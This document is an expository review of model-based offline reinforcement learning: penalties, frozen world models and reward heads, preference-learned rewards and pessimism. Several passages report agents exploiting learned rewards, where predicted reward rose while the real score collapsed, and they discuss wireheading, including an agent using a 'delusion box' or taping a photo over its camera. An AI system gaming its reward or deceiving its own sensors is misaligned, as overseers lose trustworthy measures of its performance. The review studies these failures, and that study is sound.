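AntMaze, like the workshop, also rewards only success. Ni and colleagues attribute NEUBAY's failures there to difficult contact dynamics and the lack of reward before the robot reaches the goal. LEQ's lead doesn't support uncertainty penalties on rewards, because LEQ uses pessimistic value estimates instead. When Ni and colleagues added a reward penalty to NEUBAY, its average score on the four mazes where it had scored above zero fell from 43.2 to 12.0 or lower at every penalty strength they tried.

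The policy's ability to adapt matters little on locomotion, although the two-lever example suggests that it is what makes NEUBAY work. When Ni and colleagues removed the memory, so that the policy received only the current state, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Long rollouts therefore explain NEUBAY's performance on the locomotion tasks better than adaptation does. In the four mazes, however, removing the memory reduced the average score from 43.2 to 1.3.

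### What remains of the case for penalties

Some of the best evidence for penalties comes from NEUBAY's own ablations. On Hopper's medium data, which come from a single policy, NEUBAY scored 54.2, about half the score of the leading conservative methods. Adding a moderate uncertainty penalty, with no other changes, raised the score to 105.8. A much weaker penalty raised the score on Hopper's random data from 24.5 to 48.2, and a stronger one helped on recordings of people manipulating a pen.

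No single penalty strength helped on every dataset. On D4RL's locomotion data, the best fixed penalty gave an average score of 80.4, about the same as no penalty, and the strongest cut it to 57.4. Choosing the best tested strength for each dataset, including zero, would raise the average to 86.8, above VIPO's. Nearly all of that gain comes from the two Hopper datasets. But this choice would require scores from the real environment. NEUBAY also relies on real trials, since Ni and colleagues used such scores to tune two other settings for each dataset.

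NEUBAY is also more pessimistic than its objective suggests. It uses uncertainty to decide where rollouts end. It trains its value function with REDQ, which keeps ten value networks and bootstraps from the lower estimate of two picked at random. Ni and colleagues regard this as a general stabiliser, since it was developed for online learning, but note that it may cause mild underestimation. Replacing REDQ with SAC lowered the D4RL average from 80.1 to 70.3. On most datasets, NEUBAY also gives logged data at least half the weight in training, which Ni and colleagues describe as a soft way to limit trust in the model.

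Other researchers have kept the penalty and adopted longer rollouts. In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) build a world model meant to simulate whole episodes, which can last 1,000 steps on D4RL's locomotion tasks. Ni and colleagues say that it performs strongly with an uncertainty penalty, and that its long rollouts help most when the penalty is strong and can reduce performance when it is weak. This makes sense if long rollouts remove bootstrapping errors but give the policy more time to exploit the model's errors.

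*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two uses of uncertainty by subtracting a penalty while the rollout stays where the model seems reliable and stopping the rollout when it leaves that region. In the proof, an action outside the region counts as an error as large as the highest possible value, as in MOReL, while an error inside it counts only as much as the estimated uncertainty.

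Ni and colleagues recommend bringing penalties back where safety matters more than average performance. A policy that learns by experiment after deployment suits tasks where failed experiments do little harm, but a workshop that wants to break fewer mugs has good reason to accept a lower average return.

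## The view that the model and reward must keep learning as the policy changes

Penalties and pessimistic values limit the damage from a frozen model's errors without correcting them. Supporters of continued learning want to correct the errors with new data. As a policy trains, it reaches states that the original logs cover poorly, and only new experience in those states can reveal what happens there.

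Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in *WoVR+* for a video model of a simulated robot. They sampled exploratory actions from a policy, ran them in the simulator, and compared the resulting video with the model's prediction. Predictions for the head camera averaged 22.3 decibels on PSNR, a standard measure of image accuracy, for ordinary held-out recordings and 18.6 for the exploratory actions. That drop corresponds to more than twice the squared pixel error. The two tests used different clips, so the comparison is rough.

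### Alternating data collection and training

On harder tasks, an agent can reach some parts of the environment only after it has learned to act well. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop for such tasks:

1. Start with an untrained world model and controller.
2. Run the controller in the real environment and record what happens.
3. Train the model on the recordings, with the reward among its predictions, and train the controller inside the model.
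4. If the agent hasn't solved the task, return to step 2.

They also suggested rewarding the controller, in the real environment, for reaching states that the model predicts badly.

The Dreamer agents before Dreamer 4 made this kind of loop standard practice. The first Dreamer begins with five episodes of random actions, then alternates between 100 training updates and one new episode in the real environment. Each update uses recorded sequences of 50 steps and imagined rollouts of 15 steps.

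*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists continuous grounding in real experience among the practical requirements for world models in robotics. One of its examples is DayDreamer, which applied Dreamer's method to physical robots. However, an agent that keeps learning from real experience also collects better data as it improves, so DayDreamer's success doesn't show how much worse it would have performed with a frozen model.

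### Reward models trained only on early feedback

Experiments on learned rewards come closer to isolating the effect of a freeze. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the true reward. A person compared two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a network learned a reward $\hat{r}$ that would explain the choices. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

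$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_{t} \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_{t} \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_{t} \hat{r}(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The policy trained on $\hat{r}$ while new comparisons of its latest behaviour kept arriving. It acted in the real game or simulator, so errors in learned dynamics could not affect its training.

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, using 700 for each simulated robotics task and, with minor exceptions, 5,500 for each Atari game. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Human mistakes cannot explain the result, because the comparisons came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

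Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy visits different states as it trains, so a reward predictor fitted early captures only part of the true reward. Early Pong clips probably show many lost points and few won ones, which would teach the predictor that missing the ball is bad but very little about winning.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested freezing the reward model at a later point, on nine games. They took the reward model from each game's most successful run, after 6,800 comparisons spread through training, and used it unchanged to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private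 Eye, where its predicted reward climbed while its real score collapsed.

The earlier feedback had corrected the tricks that the first agent found, but the new agent could find others. With continuing feedback, annotators can mark down a trick once it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance with continuing feedback, but found persistent exploitation of the reward only when the feedback was frozen. They report no such collapse in the other six games, so the danger depends on the task. The three failures were all in games chosen because they are hard to explore.

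### World-VLA-Loop

Recent robotics work applies the same argument to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Researchers usually train VLAs first to copy demonstrations, and several groups now improve them by reinforcement learning inside a video model.

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adapts a pretrained video generator, Cosmos-Predict 2, to predict the images that follow from a sequence of arm movements. Liu, Bai and colleagues found that existing video models often showed a successful grasp when the gripper had narrowly missed. They therefore trained theirs on near misses as well as successes, first with 35,000 simulated recordings and then with about 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task. Without the near misses, the share of predicted videos with the right outcome fell from 90% to 54% on a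 real-robot test.

A small reward head reads the video model's latents and predicts success. The two train together, on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda \sum_t (\hat{r}_t - r_t)^2$$

The reward labels also improve the video. Without the reward head, the share of videos with the right outcome fell by 10 to 24 percentage points in three tests. The head judged 76% to 94% of rollouts correctly, depending on the task.

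The wrong judgements matter because of how the policy learns. GRPO, the training algorithm, has the policy attempt a task several times in the model, here eight, and compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the group's mean and standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Suppose all eight attempts fail but the reward head counts one as a success. That attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the misclassified attempt.

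After a round of training, Liu and colleagues run the new policy on the real robot, add its successes and near misses to the dataset, and retrain the video model and reward head. They then restart policy training from the cloned policy.

| Real task (% success) | Cloned policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 |

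In the first round, the model had not captured where the gripper needed to be. The cube policy exploited this error and learned unhelpful movements, such as going in front of the cube. Once the model's training data included those attempts, the next policy pushed the cube much more precisely, which is the correction that supporters of continued learning expect.

The success rates are weaker evidence. Each comes from 30 attempts, and the second round added only four successes per task, which could easily be chance. The second model's data was also larger as well as newer, and Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of data from the old policy. Their simulator results support a frozen model instead. On six tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, a single round raised the average success rate from 82.9% to 95.7%.

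### WoVR

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison. Its method defends against a faulty video model in two ways, by shortening the imagined rollouts and by retraining the model.

A rollout normally begins at the start of the task, so errors can build up before the arm touches anything. WoVR starts some rollouts from a keyframe, a recorded moment shortly before the point where the cloned policy tends to fail. The model receives the first frame of the recording and the four frames leading up to that moment. In the workshop, such a rollout might begin with the mug already above the shelf, so the model would only have to predict the release.

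Jiang and colleagues first fit the model to 1,500 attempts by the cloned policy, then train the policy inside it. They run the improved policy for 1,000 more attempts in the target environment and use these to refine the model before resuming policy training. A separate small network evaluates success from the predicted images.

The tests of each part used two groups of ten LIBERO tasks and started from policies cloned from very few demonstrations. The versions with a frozen model never retrained it.

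| Version (% success) | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
| Frozen model, 1,500 old-policy attempts | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| Frozen model, 2,500 old-policy attempts | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| Retrained model, no keyframes | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Retrained model with keyframes | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

The third and last rows use the same number of real attempts. Taking 1,000 of them from the improved policy instead of the old one added 5.0 points, whereas adding 1,000 from the old policy to the first 1,500 added only 1.7. Attempts from the improved policy were therefore more informative than further attempts from the old one. But the model that was never retrained still produced 27.5 of the 32.5 points gained, so freezing it lost a modest part of the benefit.

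The learning curves fit this account. Before the retraining, success in the model could keep rising while success in the real environment lagged. After the retraining, the gap narrowed.

Across all four LIBERO groups, the full method, which used 2,500 real attempts to train a world model, raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. Training the policy directly on the same attempts, without a world model, achieved only 44.6%.

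On physical robots, however, Jiang and colleagues left out the retraining to save effort. Average success over three tasks still rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on the less precise AgileX Piper. To give the model more varied data, they had recorded attempts by several versions of the cloned policy, saved at different points in its training. These gains are evidence for freezing a model after collecting varied data, but the robot experiments did not test training the model and policy together.

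### Changing the model without new data

A model can also keep changing when nobody can collect more data. RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in 2022, first fits a model to the logs in the usual way, then trains it against the policy. While the policy tries to raise its return in the model, $\hat{J}_\theta(\pi)$, the model's weights $\theta$ change to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = c\,\hat{J}_\theta(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \hat{p}_\theta(s', r \mid s, a)\right]$$

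The first term, weighted by a small constant $c$, makes the current policy do worse in the model. The second keeps the model's predictions close to the logs. The logs contain thousands of examples of mugs lowered gently onto the shelf, so predicting that those mugs break would greatly increase the loss. They contain no examples of a mug surviving a drop from ten centimetres, so predicting that such a mug breaks would barely increase it. Because the first term depends on the current policy, the model becomes pessimistic about each new action the policy tries to exploit.

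RAMBO needs no separate estimate of uncertainty, but it learns nothing new about the world. If the logs don't cover a safe, faster way to shelve mugs, it may look as bad as dropping them. The network predicts the reward along with the next state, so adversarial training can also push down the predicted reward, making it an intentionally low estimate rather than the model's best one.

### What continued learning costs

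Collecting fresh data requires real attempts, and the policy that most needs testing may have learned to exploit the model. The workshop has to let the arm break some mugs to discover that dropping them is a mistake. Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt can also leave a robot unable to continue until someone steps in. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe resetting the scene and watching the robot as the main limit on how many attempts a laboratory can collect.

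A reward that keeps changing is harder to learn from. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms partly because they work better with a changing reward, and adjusted one of them to explore more. Value functions are especially affected because they add up predicted rewards that may already be out of date.

The scale of the reward can also change, even if people's preferences don't. In the preference formula, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions when the clips have equal length, so comparisons alone can't determine where zero lies. Ibarz and colleagues therefore rescaled the reward every 100,000 steps to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. As clips of better play are added, a clip of average play can go from a positive reward to a negative one.

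The policy also affects which data are available to correct its own reward. New attempts tend to correct the scores of overrated actions, but the policy avoids underrated actions, so their scores may never be corrected. If the reward head wrongly scores holding a mug by the handle as a failure, the arm will stop holding mugs that way and produce no new examples of that grip.

New labels can also be wrong. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human annotators tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This trapped agents in repetitive, useless behaviour rather than encouraging exploration, even though feedback continued throughout training.

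### Retraining between freezes

Defenders of freezing can reply that a freeze doesn't have to be permanent. Zhou and colleagues describe WoVR's model as frozen during each phase of policy training, refined on new attempts, then frozen again. Within a phase, the policy still trains in a fixed environment. In Murphy's two-player game, this gives the model player a few moves instead of one. Engineers can check each new model on held-out recordings before using it and collect the real attempts in supervised batches.

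Researchers must then choose when to retrain. WoVR's curves suggest doing so when success keeps rising in the model but not in reality. Detecting that gap takes real attempts, and with 30 attempts and a true success rate near 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a small gap would go unnoticed. Each round also takes computing time. In World-VLA-Loop, adapting the video model to a task took about four hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and a round of policy training took 25 to 35 hours. Liu and colleagues start each round from the cloned policy, which discards habits learned from the old model's errors but also discards useful progress.

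The world model and the reward can be updated on different schedules. Guo and colleagues alternate between real attempts, world-model updates and policy training on tasks such as opening a book and scooping nuts into a bowl. In the first round they fine-tune the model that judges success, but they update the world model in every round. Success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and they attribute 11.6 points to the world model's rollouts. The policy also trained directly on successful real attempts, so much of the benefit of the new data probably didn't come through the world model.

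Their arrangement would suit the workshop, where a mug on the shelf always counts as success but each new policy may fail in new ways. It works only if the fixed judge still recognises success in the images that later policies and world models produce.

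## Whether a frozen reward head keeps its meaning

A judge of success can stay exactly the same while the policies and world models around it change, and still stop measuring success. The phrase "keeps its meaning" covers four questions, and freezing answers them differently:

1. Does the head still compute the same function? Yes, because its weights are fixed.
2. Do its inputs still stand for the same things? Only if engineers also freeze the encoder and any other network that feeds the head.
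3. Is the head right about the states that the new policy reaches? Freezing can't ensure this, because it depends on the data that trained the head.
4. Does the policy come to pursue what the head scores? Not necessarily. Some policies behave well after training on the wrong reward.

### The same function, with the same mistakes

Fixed weights give the same output for the same input, except that reward networks often rescale their output using running averages, which can keep changing after the weights are frozen. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze the averages too when they reused learned rewards in grid worlds. They note that multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the best policy. That is true when every episode has the same length, but not in the workshop, where shelving the mug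 ends the attempt. If rescaling added 0.1 to the reward at every step, an arm that never shelved the mug would collect 10 in total, while one that shelved it after 17 steps would collect about 2.5.

Freezing also preserves any faults the reward already had. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, some of the rewards learned from human comparisons differed from the game's score from the start. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down deaths, which the score doesn't punish, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Comparisons also convey the size of reward differences badly, because a person who prefers a reward of 11 to one of 10 gives the same label as a person who prefers 100 to 10.

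### A fixed head on a changing encoder

Suppose the workshop's encoder compresses each camera image into two numbers. The first, $u$, is 1 when the mug is upright and 0 when it is on its side. The second, $p$, is 1 when the gripper is at the shelf and 0 when it has withdrawn. The frozen reward head returns $u$.

The engineers then go on training the encoder to reconstruct images. The reconstruction loss depends only on whether the decoder can recover the image, so it doesn't matter which number carries which fact. Training could therefore rotate the two numbers by some angle $\theta$:

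$$z_1 = u\cos\theta + p\sin\theta, \qquad z_2 = -u\sin\theta + p\cos\theta$$

A decoder that trains alongside the encoder learns the reverse rotation and rebuilds every image as well as before. The head still returns $z_1$.

| Rotation | Score for an upright mug, gripper withdrawn | Score for a fallen mug, gripper at the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
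| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 |

After a 90° rotation, the head rewards fallen mugs, even though its weights have not changed and the reconstruction loss has not risen. Real drift would be messier than a rotation, and it could be worse than random. If the policy's loss can change the encoder, training can raise the predicted reward by changing the latents of ordinary images, which may be easier than learning to shelve mugs.

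A little evidence suggests that sharing layers causes problems. Ibarz and colleagues expected the policy and the reward model to benefit from sharing vision layers, since both had to learn to process images from the same games. But sharing weights destabilised training, and so did copying weights from the policy to the reward model. They list this among ideas that failed and give no numbers. Their reward model was also still learning, so drift is only one possible cause.

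They also found by accident that a small mismatch in how they blanked out the score on demonstration frames and on game frames cut the agent's results to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The policy failed there, not the reward model, but a reward head could also come to depend on a patch of the image that nobody considers part of the task.

Freezing the encoder removes the problem, and Dreamer 4 freezes both its encoder and the transformer whose output feeds the reward head. Hafner and colleagues say that engineers who want to train the transformer further must continue the reward and dynamics losses. In the workshop example, a continuing reward loss would move the head's weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(\cos\theta, -\sin\theta)$ as the encoder rotated, so the score would still track whether the mug was upright. The head would keep its meaning by computing a different function.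 But the loss can only correct the head on labelled recordings, so it doesn't protect the meaning of latents that no recording produces.

### Latents that no image produced

In an imagined rollout, the encoder produces latents only for the opening frames, and the dynamics model generates the rest, which make up almost all of the rollout. The reward head's inputs therefore change from encoded latents to generated ones, even when every network is frozen.

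Suppose a mug dropped from ten centimetres stays upright 45% of the time, and let $u$ be 1 if it stays upright and 0 if it doesn't. A dynamics model that predicts the average outcome will give $u = 0.45$, a value that no real image produces. A success classifier trained only on real images sees only $u = 0$ and $u = 1$, so its training data don't determine where the cut-off between them should be. If the cut-off falls at 0.4, the classifier will count every predicted drop from that height as a success, even though it makes no mistakes on real images. Two of the three Flappy Bird heads failed in a similar way when they missed a crash in predicted latents.

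Dreamer 4's training narrows this gap in two ways. Hafner and colleagues fit the reward head while the transformer is still learning to remove noise, so the head trains on imperfect latents from the beginning. During rollouts, they slightly corrupt the earlier latents fed to the transformer to make it robust to small flaws in its own output. Neither measure trains the head on the larger errors that build up late in a rollout.

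### Arguments for a fixed objective

The theoretical case for fixed objectives is older than most of these systems, and it asks for more than frozen weights.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from a problem raised by Ring and Orseau, who imagined an agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that alters the agent's observations. An agent that receives its reward as part of its observations can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. If $P$ is the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $rP + (1 - P)$, where $r$ is the average reward the agent earns without the box. With $r = 0.8$, the agent will certainly prefer the box once $P$ exceeds about 0.83, and exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1.

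Hibbard proposes to define the agent's utility (the score it tries to maximise) on its model of the world instead of on what it observes. The agent first infers a model $q$ from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then averages utility over the internal states $z$ that the model considers possible:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Suppose the robot arm tapes a photograph of a shelved mug over its camera. A reward computed from the image would be 1. A utility computed from a model that has recorded the taping might be only 0.02, the model's probability that the mug is shelved, so the arm gains nothing by deceiving itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* demonstrates this with two examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

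A frozen reward head only partly fits this description. If it receives the latent of a single image, the photograph and the real mug produce the same latent and therefore the same reward. If it receives a summary of recent frames, as in Dreamer 4, it could in principle distinguish them, but only if the taping is still within the model's short memory and the model has learned in training what taping a photograph over a camera does.

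Hibbard also faces the problem of the changing encoder. The designer has to state the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must begin as a specification, such as a description or pictures of a mug on a shelf, which the agent matches to some structure in the model. If the match fails, the agent either fails or keeps searching. Hibbard suggests using a separate "training utility function" until the agent's model is good enough, then switching to the real one, which resembles training in stages. But he expects many real agents to keep learning their models after the switch. His later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a utility function defined on a model inferred from the whole history must itself depend on the whole history. The specification stays fixed even if the weights change.

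*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the argument that agents have no incentive to delude themselves if their utility functions depend only on the inner state of their world models. A footnote records Hibbard's objection that his own utility functions differ from these in spirit.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, deals directly with what happens when the representation changes. An ontology here is the set of states in which an agent describes the world. If the goal refers to states in the old ontology and the agent adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be defined. de Blanc's remedy is a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The agent scores a new state by translating it back and applying the old utility function $U$:

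$$U_{\text{new}} = U \circ \phi$$

In the workshop example, $\phi$ is the reverse rotation, and applying it before the frozen head restores every score.

That map is easy to write down because the example specifies the rotation. de Blanc looks for a map when none is given, using only the structure of the two models. A good map should let each model predict the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. In his test case, an agent's goal is to be at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it models as four cells. It can observe only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then replaced by one with five cells. The best of ten runs of a simple search matched the two right-hand ends with near certainty and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old interior cells. The translated goal was still the right-hand end. de Blanc calls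 the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies, which would include the latents of a video model.

LeCun's 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, keeps part of the agent's objective fixed. A hard-wired intrinsic cost measures the agent's immediate discomfort, and a trainable critic predicts future cost. Hard-wiring the intrinsic cost is meant to prevent learning from altering the agent's basic drives. A frozen reward head also stays fixed during policy training, but it was learned from earlier data, so it can be wrong where those data were sparse.

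### New agents trained on a frozen reward

The most direct test of whether a learned reward is accurate outside its training data is to freeze it and train a new agent on it from scratch. McKinney and colleagues did this with the simulated HalfCheetah, whose true reward is simple and known. They first trained an agent and its reward network together. A program chose between pairs of 50-step clips depending on the true reward, and the network learned from 2,000 of these comparisons over 50 rounds. They then froze the reward network and used the same algorithm to train a newly initialised agent on it. Both agents acted in the real simulator, so world-model errors could not affect the results.

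They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, with totals from one million to eight million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

More practice improved the original agents, which had trained alongside the learned rewards, but made the new agents worse. Researchers who judged the rewards by the original agents' performance, as in most earlier work, would have ranked the rewards in the wrong order.

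With eight million steps, the original agent soon became good, so most of the clips showed good running. With one million, the clips covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward network in the eight-million-step case learned fine distinctions among good runs but little about how to get from flailing to running, which every new agent must do first. If so, the new agents failed in states worse than the training data rather than in new, better ones.

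This affects how well the result applies to Dreamer 4, whose policy starts imagined training as a clone of human play and so may never need guidance through an early stage of aimless actions. The same reward head might work well for a cloned policy but not for one that starts from random weights.

A second experiment produced the more familiar failure, in which an agent finds a false reward. The world was a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a gap two cells wide, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. Original agents mostly stayed there, so few clips showed the outside half, and a single reward network sometimes gave outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell. Some new agents did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues used the average of five networks as the reward, every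 new agent did at least as well as its original.

Averaging helps because a new agent looks for the highest score. Suppose each network's error in each of about 200 outside cells is an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 200 such errors is typically about 2.7. Averaging five networks divides it by $\sqrt{5}$, to about 1.2. If the best inside cell scores 2, an agent with one network will usually go outside, and an agent with five will usually stay inside. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal this difference.

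In a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells, the new agents did no worse, even though the learned rewards had moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps of practice, by a measure that ignores scale. McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and rewards are simple and that the failures in complex games may have other causes.

The Atari experiments come closest to testing that. New agents trained on a frozen reward model did much worse in three of nine games. Those failures are instructive because the rewards had looked good. Ibarz and colleagues checked predicted reward against true reward on the play of agents that had trained alongside the reward model. For reward models trained on comparisons generated by a program, the two generally agreed well, especially when added up over 1,000 steps, but agreement was looser over 25 steps. They explain that an agent can exploit this looseness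 in games where it can collect a badly timed reward repeatedly.

The comparisons were also sparse. Each of the 6,800 comparisons used two 25-step clips, for a total of 340,000 steps. That is less than 1% of the 50 million steps in a training run, and the reward for the rest was an extrapolation.

The 2026 Boxing experiments support the same conclusion for a reward head inside a world model, since the head that improved slightly on held-out data produced a much worse policy. Held-out data come from the old behaviour, so they can't test the head on the new policy's behaviour.

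One remedy is to train the reward head on more varied data before freezing it. McKinney and colleagues describe earlier work in which Reddy and colleagues used a world model to generate varied hypothetical behaviour and asked people to score it. The workshop's owners could do the same with imagined drops, tilts and near misses, without breaking any real mugs. But they would be judging the model's predictions, so if it wrongly showed a dropped mug landing upright, they would label the drop a success in good faith.

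### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Even a reward head that is right everywhere may have little influence on the policy. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents to find out how much offline methods depend on their reward labels. They replaced the true reward in standard datasets with zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its negative, then ran five offline algorithms, none of which uses a world model. The table gives average D4RL scores on the true task over ten runs for ATAC, one of the two algorithms that are provably pessimistic.

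| Dataset | Logged behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper's medium data, agents trained to minimise the true reward hopped forward about twice as well as the policy that collected the data. They stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the logs. But on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, training on any of the wrong rewards roughly halved the score.

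Li and colleagues explain the difference by combining two facts. Pessimistic methods assign very low values to anything outside the data, so whatever the reward, the policy learns to stay where the data are. They call this a survival instinct. In effect, the policy solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}^{\pi} \leq 0$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the dataset and $c$ is a cost of 1 for every state and action that the logs don't contain. The other fact concerns the data. A Hopper episode stops when the body falls, so long recordings are recordings of successful hopping, and a policy that wants to remain among recorded states has to keep hopping. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, good or bad, so staying within the data tells the policy nothing about running fast.

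A small grid world shows the mechanism. The agent has to reach a key without touching lava. The dataset has 100 identical episodes that reach the key and 400 that end when the agent touches the lava. Behaviour cloning copies the majority, goes into the lava and earns −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration earns 0.92, the best possible return, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. The method assumes the worst about what happens after the lava, because the dataset doesn't cover it, and so favours the key episodes, which are the only ones that last to the end.

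Some other algorithms were less robust than ATAC. CQL scored 81.4 on Walker2d's medium data with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward. For the wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues also removed the recorded moments of falling, because otherwise falling would count as part of the data. This removal alone changed ATAC's score on Hopper's medium data only from 84.8 to 88.1. A more serious limitation is that they used the true score to tune the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each false reward, so the agents got some information about the real task.

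The workshop's data probably resemble Hopper's more than HalfCheetah's. Li and colleagues tested 15 simulated manipulation tasks in which an episode ended when the policy reached the goal, while failed episodes ran until the time limit. On peg insertion, policies trained with the negated reward succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 82% for the true reward and 58% for behaviour cloning. An arm trained pessimistically on logs from a competent program might therefore shelve mugs regardless of what its reward head returned.

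### What the analysis implies for MOPO and MOReL

Li and colleagues analysed MOPO and MOReL mathematically, in versions that learn the reward as well as the dynamics, but they didn't run any method with a world model. They asked whether a method is pessimistic enough to do well under every reward function that matches the labels on the data and falls as low as some $-R$ elsewhere. A policy can do well under all of these functions only if it rarely leaves the data.

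They prove that it holds for MOReL if the penalty for reaching an unknown state-action pair is at least $R$. In their version, a pair is unknown if two models that fit the logs well predict very different rewards or next states for it. Any pair missing from the logs therefore counts as unknown, because one model can always be altered to predict a reward of the opposite sign there without fitting the logs any worse. The bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of logged steps, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

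They state the same result for MOPO but omit the proof. The result requires the penalty outside the data to be on the scale of the largest possible value, which is 100 when $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

Practical versions differ in both respects. Neural networks trained on the same logs often make similar predictions for unfamiliar actions, so a practical detector will pass some actions that the proof would exclude. MOPO's penalty coefficients on D4RL were between 0.5 and 5, and its success on the relabelled jumping task shows that its policies can respond to a new reward. It is therefore an open question whether practical model-based methods have a survival instinct, and the answer probably depends on how strong the penalty is.

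### Editing the reward head under strong pessimism

Suppose the old program always gripped mugs by the rim, and the owners now want the arm to use the handle. They edit the reward head to subtract 0.5 for a rim grip, then retrain the policy in the same frozen world model. Without the edit or any uncertainty penalty, either grip would earn 0.84 in the model. With the edit, the rim grip earns 0.34. The handle grip is missing from the logs, so its uncertainty is, say, 0.4, and with a penalty coefficient of 5 it earns $0.84 - 2 = -1.16$. The new policy therefore still grips the rim. The edit would have to subtract more than 2 to change that, or more than 100 under MOReL's hard stop.

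Li and colleagues raise the same concern about social biases in data, which relabelling the reward may not easily correct. Changing the data is the more reliable way to change such a policy. In 16 simulated safety tasks, they deleted every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of these algorithms, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit in nine tasks without receiving any cost information. For the workshop, recordings of a person guiding the arm to a few dozen handle grips would probably be more effective than any edit to the reward head.

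Strong pessimism also helps, because a policy that barely responds to a correct edit will barely respond to a mistake in the head. But good behaviour is then weak evidence that the head is right. Li and colleagues recommend routinely checking offline methods by training them on wrong rewards. They measure a dataset's helpfulness by dividing the best achievable score by the largest loss in score under any of the three false rewards. If the best score is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. The workshop's owners could run the same check by training a second policy with the head's output set to zero. If that policy shelved mugs just as well, the first policy's success would not be due to the reward head.

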